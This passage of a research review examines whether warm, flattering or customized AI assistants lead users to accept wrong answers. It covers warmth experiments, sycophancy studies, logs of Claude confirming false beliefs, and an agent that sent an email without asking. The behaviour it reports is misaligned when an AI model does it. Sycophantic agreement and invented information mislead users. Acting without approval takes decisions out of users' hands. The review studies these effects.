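In contrast, Omri Gillath and colleagues (2021) found that making people feel less secure in their attachments lowered their trust in AI and making them feel more secure raised it, as reported in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2023). Both findings could be right, since an anxious person might follow an AI's estimate without trusting AI in general.

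Neither study tests whether growing attached to an assistant makes people check its answers less. Participants in the photograph experiments had no history with the AI that advised them.

### Friendly and neutral versions of the same answer

To test whether warmth makes an assistant more convincing, researchers have to keep its facts the same. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did this with 199 people and six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognized themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!"

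Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The experiment therefore measured actual checking, whereas participants in the Gemini experiment on customizing reported what they intended to do. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots.

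When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. This is the most direct evidence that warmth increases overreliance, and the difference can't be due to the warm version making more mistakes. The size of the effect is less certain. With about 100 people per group judging three wrong answers each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more (assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers), and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

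The same researchers got a different result when they tested opinions. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Its tone was either warm or neutral. For half of the participants in each tone group, it also explained its points using their job, studies or hobbies.

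The neutral assistant that made no reference to participants' backgrounds was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and adding only references to participants' backgrounds had a similar effect. The assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

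Warmth did not detectably change people's trust or their decisions. Among participants who had first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version they used. The comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points, so a modest effect remains possible. The experiment also did not test overreliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer. Participants rated even the neutral assistant above the midpoint for warmth, which left less room for emojis to make a difference.

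The flood-barrier result therefore doesn't contradict the quiz result. People who don't know a fact may take a friendly tone as a reason to believe it, while people weighing an argument may find the same tone irrelevant or suspicious. Shu and colleagues cite a 2005 study of human advisers by White that fits part of this explanation. People preferred experts for decisions that were not emotionally difficult and well-meaning advisers for those that were. They were also more confident that the well-meaning advisers were accurate.

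### Empathy after mistakes

Warmth might also affect how people respond to errors they have seen. In Tsumura and Yamada's experiment, 198 people watched an animated character try to identify animals in five sets of three pictures. In each set, it got all three right or all three wrong. For half the participants, the character used gestures and commented on its own performance to seem empathetic. Their trust changed less than the other participants' as the character succeeded and failed.

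Tsumura and Yamada regard this stability as helpful for building appropriate trust, and it may be if one bad set would otherwise make people abandon a character that is usually right. But if an assistant has become less accurate, trust that stays steady is badly calibrated. The experiment measured trust only by questionnaire and gave participants no answers to accept or reject.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

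Attachment takes longer to develop than most experiments last. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They changed the model itself, whereas Pataranutaporn and colleagues had changed only the description of a chatbot.

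A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a further list, called a steering vector, using pairs of replies in which one sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then added it to the numbers at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's original internal state, v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. Positive values of λ produced friendlier replies, with more humor, simulated emotion and interest in the user, while negative values produced more formal ones. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each of five values of λ from −1 to 1. They also assigned half the participants to discuss emotional topics and half to discuss British policy.

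The table compares average ratings for the models with positive and negative values of λ, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Difference for relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| User felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| User felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| User relied on the AI | +2.7 |

Every difference except the one for helpfulness was statistically reliable. The 95% confidence interval for helpfulness was fairly narrow, from −1.9 to 2.3. People can therefore become more attached to an AI without thinking it is more useful, which counts against a broad halo effect.

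The small rise in reliance is harder to interpret. The measure combined whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between conversations and whether they had used its information or advice. Neither question was about whether the information was right. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, although they rated the AI as 4.3 points less helpful. Reliance can evidently rise without people thinking better of the assistant, but this may be because people discussing a personal problem naturally want to continue the conversation.

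In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations as the month went on, with most of the increase in the last week, when they were about to lose access. A study based on a single conversation may therefore overestimate how appealing users will later find a warm assistant and underestimate how attached they will become.

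Attachment peaked at a moderate strength of warmth, about 0.5, and was lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 language models for warmth and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a second four-week trial, run by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

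The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's preregistered research questions, which concern these four outcomes and not whether people accepted false statements.

With time spent on ChatGPT held constant, people who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. This goes against the idea that a more human-like assistant always creates more attachment. But adjusting for time may hide part of the voice's effect, because people spent longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), and those who spent longer tended to be more dependent.

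People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so trust may have led to dependence, dependence may have led to trust, or some people may have been inclined towards both from the start. The researchers present the link as a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar correlation for behavior. Each extra point of perceived closeness to a chatbot was associated with about €1 more in donations to its charity. This may be because generous people feel closer to a chatbot that asks them to give. Donating is also not the same as believing a false claim.

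### Training a model to be warm

The third possibility, that warm assistants make more mistakes, can be tested without users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

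The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for general knowledge (4.9 points). The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better estimate for plain questions.

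An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) lists sample replies, including one from a warm model to the question of who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The reply apologized for a mix-up that had not happened and named John Swinney. The right answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

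The researchers also added personal remarks and mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case. The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
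| The question and admiration for the AI | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In these tests, users' expressions of closeness to the AI made no reliable difference to the quality of a warm model's answers.

Several checks suggest that warmth, not the extra training, caused the increase in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

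Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned from human writing to soften or avoid unwelcome truths, as people often do to be kind. Human raters may also reward warm replies over correct ones during training. If so, warmth need not always make an assistant less accurate, and developers could train for both.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how a model is made warm. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than retraining it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reuses those instructions and disputes that empathy is to blame. Kirk and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-70B within the range used in their trial kept its performance on most standard tests within 2% to 5% of the original. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained all date from 2024, and current assistants are far more capable, so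 the size of any effect today is unknown.

### Flattery that users don't notice

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy. A warm assistant can still disagree with users, and a formal one can endorse their mistakes, but warmth and sycophancy rose together in Kirk and colleagues' model. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Participants encountered a narrower range of strengths.

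In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic replies trusted the AI more, rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. However, conflicts between people rarely have a single correct answer, so these experiments do not directly measure overreliance.

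In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) used a task in which mistakes were easier to identify. They asked 24 novices to fix faulty machine learning models with the help of two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. With the sycophantic chatbot, people were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent longer relying on unhelpful replies. Most did not notice its excessive sycophancy. The experiment was small, but it suggests that sycophancy can harm users without making them wary.

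### When warmth affects both errors and belief

If a warm assistant makes more mistakes and people believe more of them, the two effects multiply. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is

e × a

where e is the assistant's error rate and a is the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Suppose a neutral assistant is wrong 20% of the time and its user accepts 60% of those errors. The user accepts 12 wrong answers in every 100. If warmth adds 7.4 points to the error rate and 10 points to acceptance, the user accepts 27.4% × 70%, or about 19 in 100. The extra errors alone would raise the total to about 16, and the extra acceptance alone would raise it to 14.

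The real increase could be larger, because a sycophantic assistant makes mistakes where its user is least likely to catch them. Suppose the shopkeeper writes that she has had a terrible week and is sure she can deduct the van. If she is wrong and the assistant agrees with her, she has little reason to check its answer. She might have made the same mistake without the assistant, but she has lost a chance to correct it and may now be more confident. Experiments that exclude cases in which the user's first answer matches the AI's would miss this harm.

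People also don't reliably find false answers less convincing than true ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for answers that the researchers had chosen, some true and some false. People adopted the false answers 82% of the time, and the assistants showed no sign of being more persuasive when they argued for true ones. The experiment varied how helpful the assistants had been earlier, not how warm they were.

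No published study appears to have shown that warmth both causes an assistant to make more factual errors and makes its users more likely to accept them. Yazan and colleagues deliberately gave their warm and neutral chatbots the same number of errors, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without users. A 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues comes closer. According to Yazan and colleagues, it found that users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. However, extroversion is not quite the same as warmth, and users can trust an adviser more without accepting more of its errors.

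Kirk and colleagues' trial also comes close, since the same steering vector made users more attached and the model more sycophantic. But they measured sycophancy on standard tests, not in participants' conversations. They also ran weekly tasks in which the AI tried to influence participants' views on moral dilemmas and their donations to charity, but left those results for a separate paper. Those results may show whether four weeks of warmth makes an AI more persuasive, but neither task has a factual answer that users could get wrong.

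## Surveys, interviews and usage records

Researchers use surveys, interviews and conversation records to study investments that users have built up over months or years. These sources capture real habits better than an hour in a laboratory does, but they rarely show what caused those habits, and researchers have seldom checked whether the assistant was right.

### What customizers say

Skjuve and colleagues surveyed 169 people in Britain and the United States who had customized an assistant in a lasting way, for example with saved instructions. Most used ChatGPT or another OpenAI service, and 89% used their assistant for practical tasks. The researchers asked open questions and grouped the answers by theme. About 24% of participants had customized their assistant to make it more trustworthy or reliable, and 19% to make it challenge them.

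Some participants who wanted reliability hoped to spend less time checking answers. Several said they were more confident in the answers because they had set the assistant's tone, sources or limits. One estimated that their assistant was over 90% accurate, and another had told theirs to "double check and triple check its answers". Skjuve and colleagues did not test the assistants' accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified.

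Participants who wanted pushback often complained that assistants agreed with them too readily. One had told an assistant to stop flattering them and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". Seeing an instruction fail like this should improve users' calibration. About 70% of participants had changed their settings after the first attempt, which means many had noticed when the results weren't what they wanted. Users can easily spot the wrong tone, but they can't tell from an answer alone that a tax rule in it has lapsed.

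Some participants felt they should keep improving or using the assistant because they had already put effort into it, much as sunk-cost theory predicts. A few worried about becoming dependent on it.

Everyone in the survey had customized an assistant, so there was no comparison group. Their accounts are consistent with the small rise in trust found in randomized experiments on customizing, but cannot be used to measure its size. The percentages also reflect only the motives people mentioned, so more than 19% might welcome an assistant that disagrees with them.

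### A university's own chatbot

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Bush and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot a few months earlier. The university had added its logo and colors, kept conversations out of model training and left out the notice under every ChatGPT chat that it can make mistakes. Both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Skjuve and colleagues cite this study as evidence that customizing an AI increases trust, but the university made these changes, not the users.

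The main analysis covered the 116 people who regularly used both. They rated each chatbot on five-point scales.

| | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Made-up or false statements noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Care taken over possible errors | 4.18 | 4.13 |

All the differences except the last were statistically reliable. People trusted the university's chatbot more, but they did not say they were less careful with it. However, answers to the three questions about care were not very consistent with one another, so the questions may have missed a real difference.

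Part of the extra trust was probably justified, because the trust questions covered the provider's intentions and integrity as well as the chatbot's ability, and the university did protect users' data better. Loyalty to the university is a less convincing explanation, because people who trusted the university more also trusted ChatGPT more, and the gap in trust between the two chatbots was not reliably larger for them.

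The gap in trust also disappeared when Hannig and colleagues compared 70 people who used only the university's chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT. Rating the two side by side may have exaggerated the difference, just as paid advice had a larger advantage in Gino's second experiment once people had received both paid and free advice. In addition, the questionnaire always asked about the university's chatbot first.

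### Why reported errors are not counted errors

The people who used both chatbots reported fewer false statements from the university's, but Hannig and colleagues found no sign that it made fewer. They asked each chatbot 50 questions that invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. With so few questions, this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, which treats the two sets of answers as independent, runs from 7 percentage points fewer errors for the university's chatbot to 31 points more. In a separate test with 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was slightly better at recognizing false answers (72% correct, compared with 70%), but that is a different skill from avoiding them.

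Users can report only the errors they notice, and the number they notice depends on three things:

errors noticed = questions asked × error rate × share of errors noticed

An invented example shows how misleading the result can be.

| | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked in a month | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 6 (15%) | 10 (10%) |
| Wrong answers the user notices | 2 | 6 |
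| Noticed errors per 100 questions | 5 | 6 |

This user remembers two errors from the university's chatbot and six from ChatGPT, and concludes that the university's is more reliable. Comparing errors per question doesn't correct the mistake, because the user catches a third of the university chatbot's errors and 60% of ChatGPT's.

Participants used the two chatbots differently. About 19% used ChatGPT several times a day, compared with 9.5% for the university's chatbot, and 67% used ChatGPT to look up information, compared with 53% for the university's chatbot. The gap in reported errors remained after Hannig and colleagues adjusted for frequency of use, but they did not adjust for the kinds of questions people asked.

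A drop in reported errors can mean that an assistant has improved or that its user has stopped checking for them. To tell these apart, researchers could ask users to donate a sample of the answers they received, have experts grade them, and then ask the users which ones they thought were wrong.

### Paying and free users

Hannig and colleagues asked participants whether they paid for ChatGPT but did not compare payers with free users on trust or checking. Among the 116 people who used both chatbots, about 12 paid and 101 did not. A comparison of these groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the gap in trust between the two chatbots. Among people who used only ChatGPT, 176 had the free version and up to 41 paid. Comparing them would be a better test, but it could still reliably detect only differences of about half a standard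 deviation or more.

A larger survey would still not provide a sound comparison if it only asked paying and free users how much they trusted their assistant, because the two groups are likely to differ in other ways besides paying.

- **Model:** A subscription often gives access to a more accurate model.
- **Frequency of use:** People who use an assistant all day have more reason to pay for it, and they may be either better at spotting its mistakes or more used to letting it work unchecked.
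- **Skill:** Experienced users may write clearer requests and get better answers.
- **Occupation:** A programmer can run the code an assistant has written and see whether it works, but many other workers get no such quick feedback. Some workers also use a subscription their employer pays for, so they have the better model without having spent anything.

Researchers could remove the first difference by showing everyone the same prepared answers, some of them wrong. They could also record frequency of use, skill, occupation and who paid, then compare people who were similar on all four. Any remaining gap might still reflect who chooses to subscribe. Following free users over time would help show whether a person's acceptance of wrong answers rose after subscribing or was already high.

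### Attachment and trust in a companion's advice

Users of companion apps are the clearest example of emotional investment. For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI. They proposed that people first form a view of the AI's mind, then feel some relationship with it, then talk to it and confide in it more, and finally become attached or dependent.

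The researchers tested 840 versions of this sequence, one for each combination of their measures. The data supported every version except those that included a measure of how positive or negative people's disclosures were. When the researchers swapped the two middle steps, about half of the supported versions still held, so the order is uncertain. General enthusiasm for a companion could also explain much of the pattern.

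Hwang and colleagues then had 110 of these users talk to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. People's ratings of their own companions predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. The two sets of ratings differed at first but grew closer from the third week. Only 84 people took part in the last week, so some of this change may have occurred because people who disliked the chatbot dropped out. The result still suggests that attachment depends partly on the user.

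Neither part of the study measured whether people trusted a companion's advice. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They analyzed 114 chat histories donated by 110 people from the same survey, leaving out those that were purely role-play. Three to five people coded each history, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority agreed on.

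Nguyen and colleagues use "emotional overreliance" to mean depending on an AI in a way that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces a person's autonomy. The term does not mean accepting wrong answers. They found at least one related behavior in 72 of the 114 histories. The table shows the five most common.

| What the user did | Histories, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treated the AI as a genuine companion | 58 (51%) |
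| Shared details of their private life | 35 (31%) |
| Treated its personal advice as trustworthy | 22 (19%) |
| Turned to it for comfort or emotional support | 16 (14%) |
| Let it judge emotionally important matters | 13 (11%) |

People treated an AI as a companion in 58 histories, but treated its advice as trustworthy in only 22 (third row). At least 36 of the 58 therefore contained no sign of such trust, though some of those conversations may never have involved advice.

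One woman's history shows that an attached user can trust an AI persona and still reject some of what it writes. She kept asking a Character.AI persona for advice about her boyfriend and told it she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. When it blamed her for the couple's problems, she objected and said she didn't need rescuing.

These histories provide little evidence about whether trust in advice grows as people become attached. For half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the history covered about two and a half hours or less. Five intense relationships also accounted for 61% of the messages that showed the behaviors in question.

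Trust may come before attachment. Hwang and colleagues draw on the theory that people become attached to a partner they find safe and reliable. To see which comes first, researchers could measure users' attachment every week and, over the same period, give them a few pieces of deliberately wrong advice. If attachment rose before users began accepting more of the wrong advice, it would be a more plausible cause of that change.

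### When users lose a model they like

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The protests are strong evidence that some users were attached to GPT-4o, but they do not show that these users believed its false statements. Someone who misses a chatbot's company may still have checked its facts. Other users objected for practical reasons, such as preferring its writing style. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar response to the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems. These reports also concern the loss of a relationship, not the quality of the app's advice.

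Restoring GPT-4o only for subscribers also gave attached users a reason to pay. A survey a month later might have found that subscribers were more attached than free users, even if paying had not increased anyone's attachment.

### Deference in conversations with Claude

Conversation logs record what users write at the time, so they do not depend on users' memory. The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

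The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One Claude model filtered out conversations where this was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. It also rated four features of the user's situation, including attachment to the AI and "authority projection" (treating the AI's judgment as superior to one's own). More than 95% of the ratings the researchers checked were within one level of a human's rating.

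According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment and about 1 in 3,900 showed severe authority projection. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion or making up information. Milder cases, such as Claude failing to correct a small factual error, occurred in about 1 in 60 conversations.

For conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, the researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user stating a false belief as fact and acting on it, or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Anthropic found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 200 conversations, so roughly a tenth of those showed signs that the user had adopted such a belief.

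Such signs became more common as each of the four features became more severe, especially attachment and authority projection. Users in these conversations often asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and usually accepted the reply with little resistance. This is the most direct evidence from real use that attachment and deference go together with uncritical acceptance.

This evidence does not establish that attachment causes uncritical acceptance. The same model rated attachment and acceptance from the same text, and some signs of deference, such as telling the AI "you know better than me", are forms of acceptance. Longer conversations also give users more opportunities to express affection and to report what they have done. People in a crisis may be more likely both to become attached and to accept bad advice.

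Many users already held the mistaken belief before talking to Claude. Claude distorted beliefs most often by agreeing with what users already thought, and they then tended to build on its answer. In those cases, a user's agreement with Claude is not in itself evidence of reliance.

Emotional investment and effort also often occurred together. Users with severe attachment commonly wrote long instructions or "memory files" that gave Claude a name, a shared history and even an anniversary. The logs cannot show whether affection or the work of building the character had more effect on how these users treated Claude's answers.

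The study could also miss ordinary overreliance. If the shopkeeper asked about her van, received the lapsed tax rule and thanked Claude, the rating model could catch the problem only by detecting that the rule had changed. The conversation wouldn't show whether she acted on the answer unless she came back and mentioned it. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, but the filter removed purely technical ones, so the results provide little evidence about programmers who accept faulty code.

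Sharma and colleagues separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favorably than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to regret what they had done, but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. A company that relied on these ratings to find errors would therefore tend to miss the ones that users believed.

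## What this means when the user is the last check

An AI company is unlikely to hear about errors that its users believed, and often nobody else looks at the output. A large firm has accountants who review one another's work, but the shopkeeper does her own books. If she uses the assistant's answer about the van in her tax return, the next person to check it may be a tax official.

This responsibility grows when people use agents, which are AI systems that act for the user, for example by sending emails, changing files or running commands. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until the user acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake. Users have to decide what an agent may do without asking, and whether to approve each of its other actions.

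### Which actions users want to approve

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They rated each task on five-point scales.

| Task | Agent's success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
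|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to approve the email far more than anything else. All 20 complained that the agent had sent it without asking, including one who acknowledged telling the agent to send it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" because many students thought the email was adequate but wished they had seen it first.

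The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, not just when the stakes are high. The assignment check had higher stakes than the email but did not provoke the same reaction. However, the tasks differed in several ways. Students also thought the agent had done worst on the email, which may explain some of the drop in trust.

Asking for approval prevents unwanted actions, but it doesn't help a user who approves a mistake. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes. The students' wish to check results by hand did not differ reliably between tasks, and the study did not test whether they would have caught errors. They had invested almost nothing in the agent. Someone who had spent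 weeks configuring it might want it to ask for approval less often, which would make sense only if they had tested it.

### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the current wording published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

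The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, border control, migration and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires the overseer to be independent of the decision to buy the system, so the manager who chose it and spent months setting it up may be the one who checks it.

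These duties cover only high-risk systems. INNOQ's *Annex III* lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. The shopkeeper's tax assistant is not in any of these groups, but a system she bought to screen job applicants usually would be.

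People who use AI privately have no duties as deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority. The European Commission's text of Article 3 excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity" from the definition. That exclusion covers someone who asks an assistant about a family holiday, but the shopkeeper uses the same assistant for business, so she is a deployer even though she works alone.

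The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

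A weaker duty already applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Until the European Union changed the Act in July, they had to ensure that staff reached a sufficient level of literacy.

Making people aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. The students in the flight simulator knew the aid was sometimes wrong but still followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Article 14 lets providers decide how to keep overseers aware, so the article's effect will depend on whether providers choose methods that change what people do.

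### When a check is worth making

Users also have to decide which answers are worth their time to check. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs 60 minutes to put right. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, a check saves on average

p × 0.8 × 60 = 48p minutes

If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worth the 2 minutes it takes. A user who believes the error rate is only 2% expects a check to save 0.96 minutes, and so stops checking. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 4.2%.

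This user's mistake does little harm, because skipping 100 checks wastes only 40 minutes overall. It would matter more if the user lost 120 minutes to each missed error. A check would then save 4.8 minutes on average, but the user would expect it to save only 1.92 and would still skip it, wasting 280 minutes over 100 answers. If each missed error wasted ten hours, even this user would expect a check to save 9.6 minutes and would make it.

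With these figures, the wrong belief changes the user's decision only when a missed error would waste between 50 and 125 minutes. If paying for an assistant or growing fond of it makes a user somewhat overconfident, the harm will come mainly from errors that waste a moderate amount of time. Greater overconfidence would extend the range, so a user who believed the error rate was 0.2% would skip the check even when a mistake would waste ten hours.

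Investment might also make checks less thorough. If the shopkeeper reads her own business plan too leniently and catches only 60% of errors, a check saves 1.8 minutes on average at the true error rate of 5% and is no longer worth making. She would do better to improve the check than to give it up, for instance by comparing each tax rule with the official guidance.

A user who stops checking also notices fewer errors, so a mistaken belief about the error rate can last. Measuring an error rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points means thoroughly checking about 460 answers. Even at 2 minutes each, that takes more than 15 hours, and most people will never do it.

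### Adjusting help to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that responds to how much the user currently trusts it. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

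Trust predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

The researchers then had the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. Giving the same kind of reasons every time helped less, and in some cases people did worse than with no reasons.

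Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to help with the science questions. The table compares 30 people who got ordinary advice with 30 whose advice changed with their level of trust.

| | Ordinary advice | Adjusted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
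| Final answers correct when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, but the method would be hard to use outside an experiment. Participants reported their trust after every problem and always found out who was right, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of each session instead. The best estimates correlated only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

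High trust can also be justified, as Srinivasan and Thomason point out, when an AI is much more accurate than its user. And if a user follows advice only to avoid wasting a fee, as sunk-cost theory predicts, they may report no more trust than anyone else. An assistant that responded only to trust would then do nothing about the fee's effect.

### Making users think first

A simpler remedy is to make users think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants. One required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company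 that wants satisfied subscribers has little reason to adopt them.

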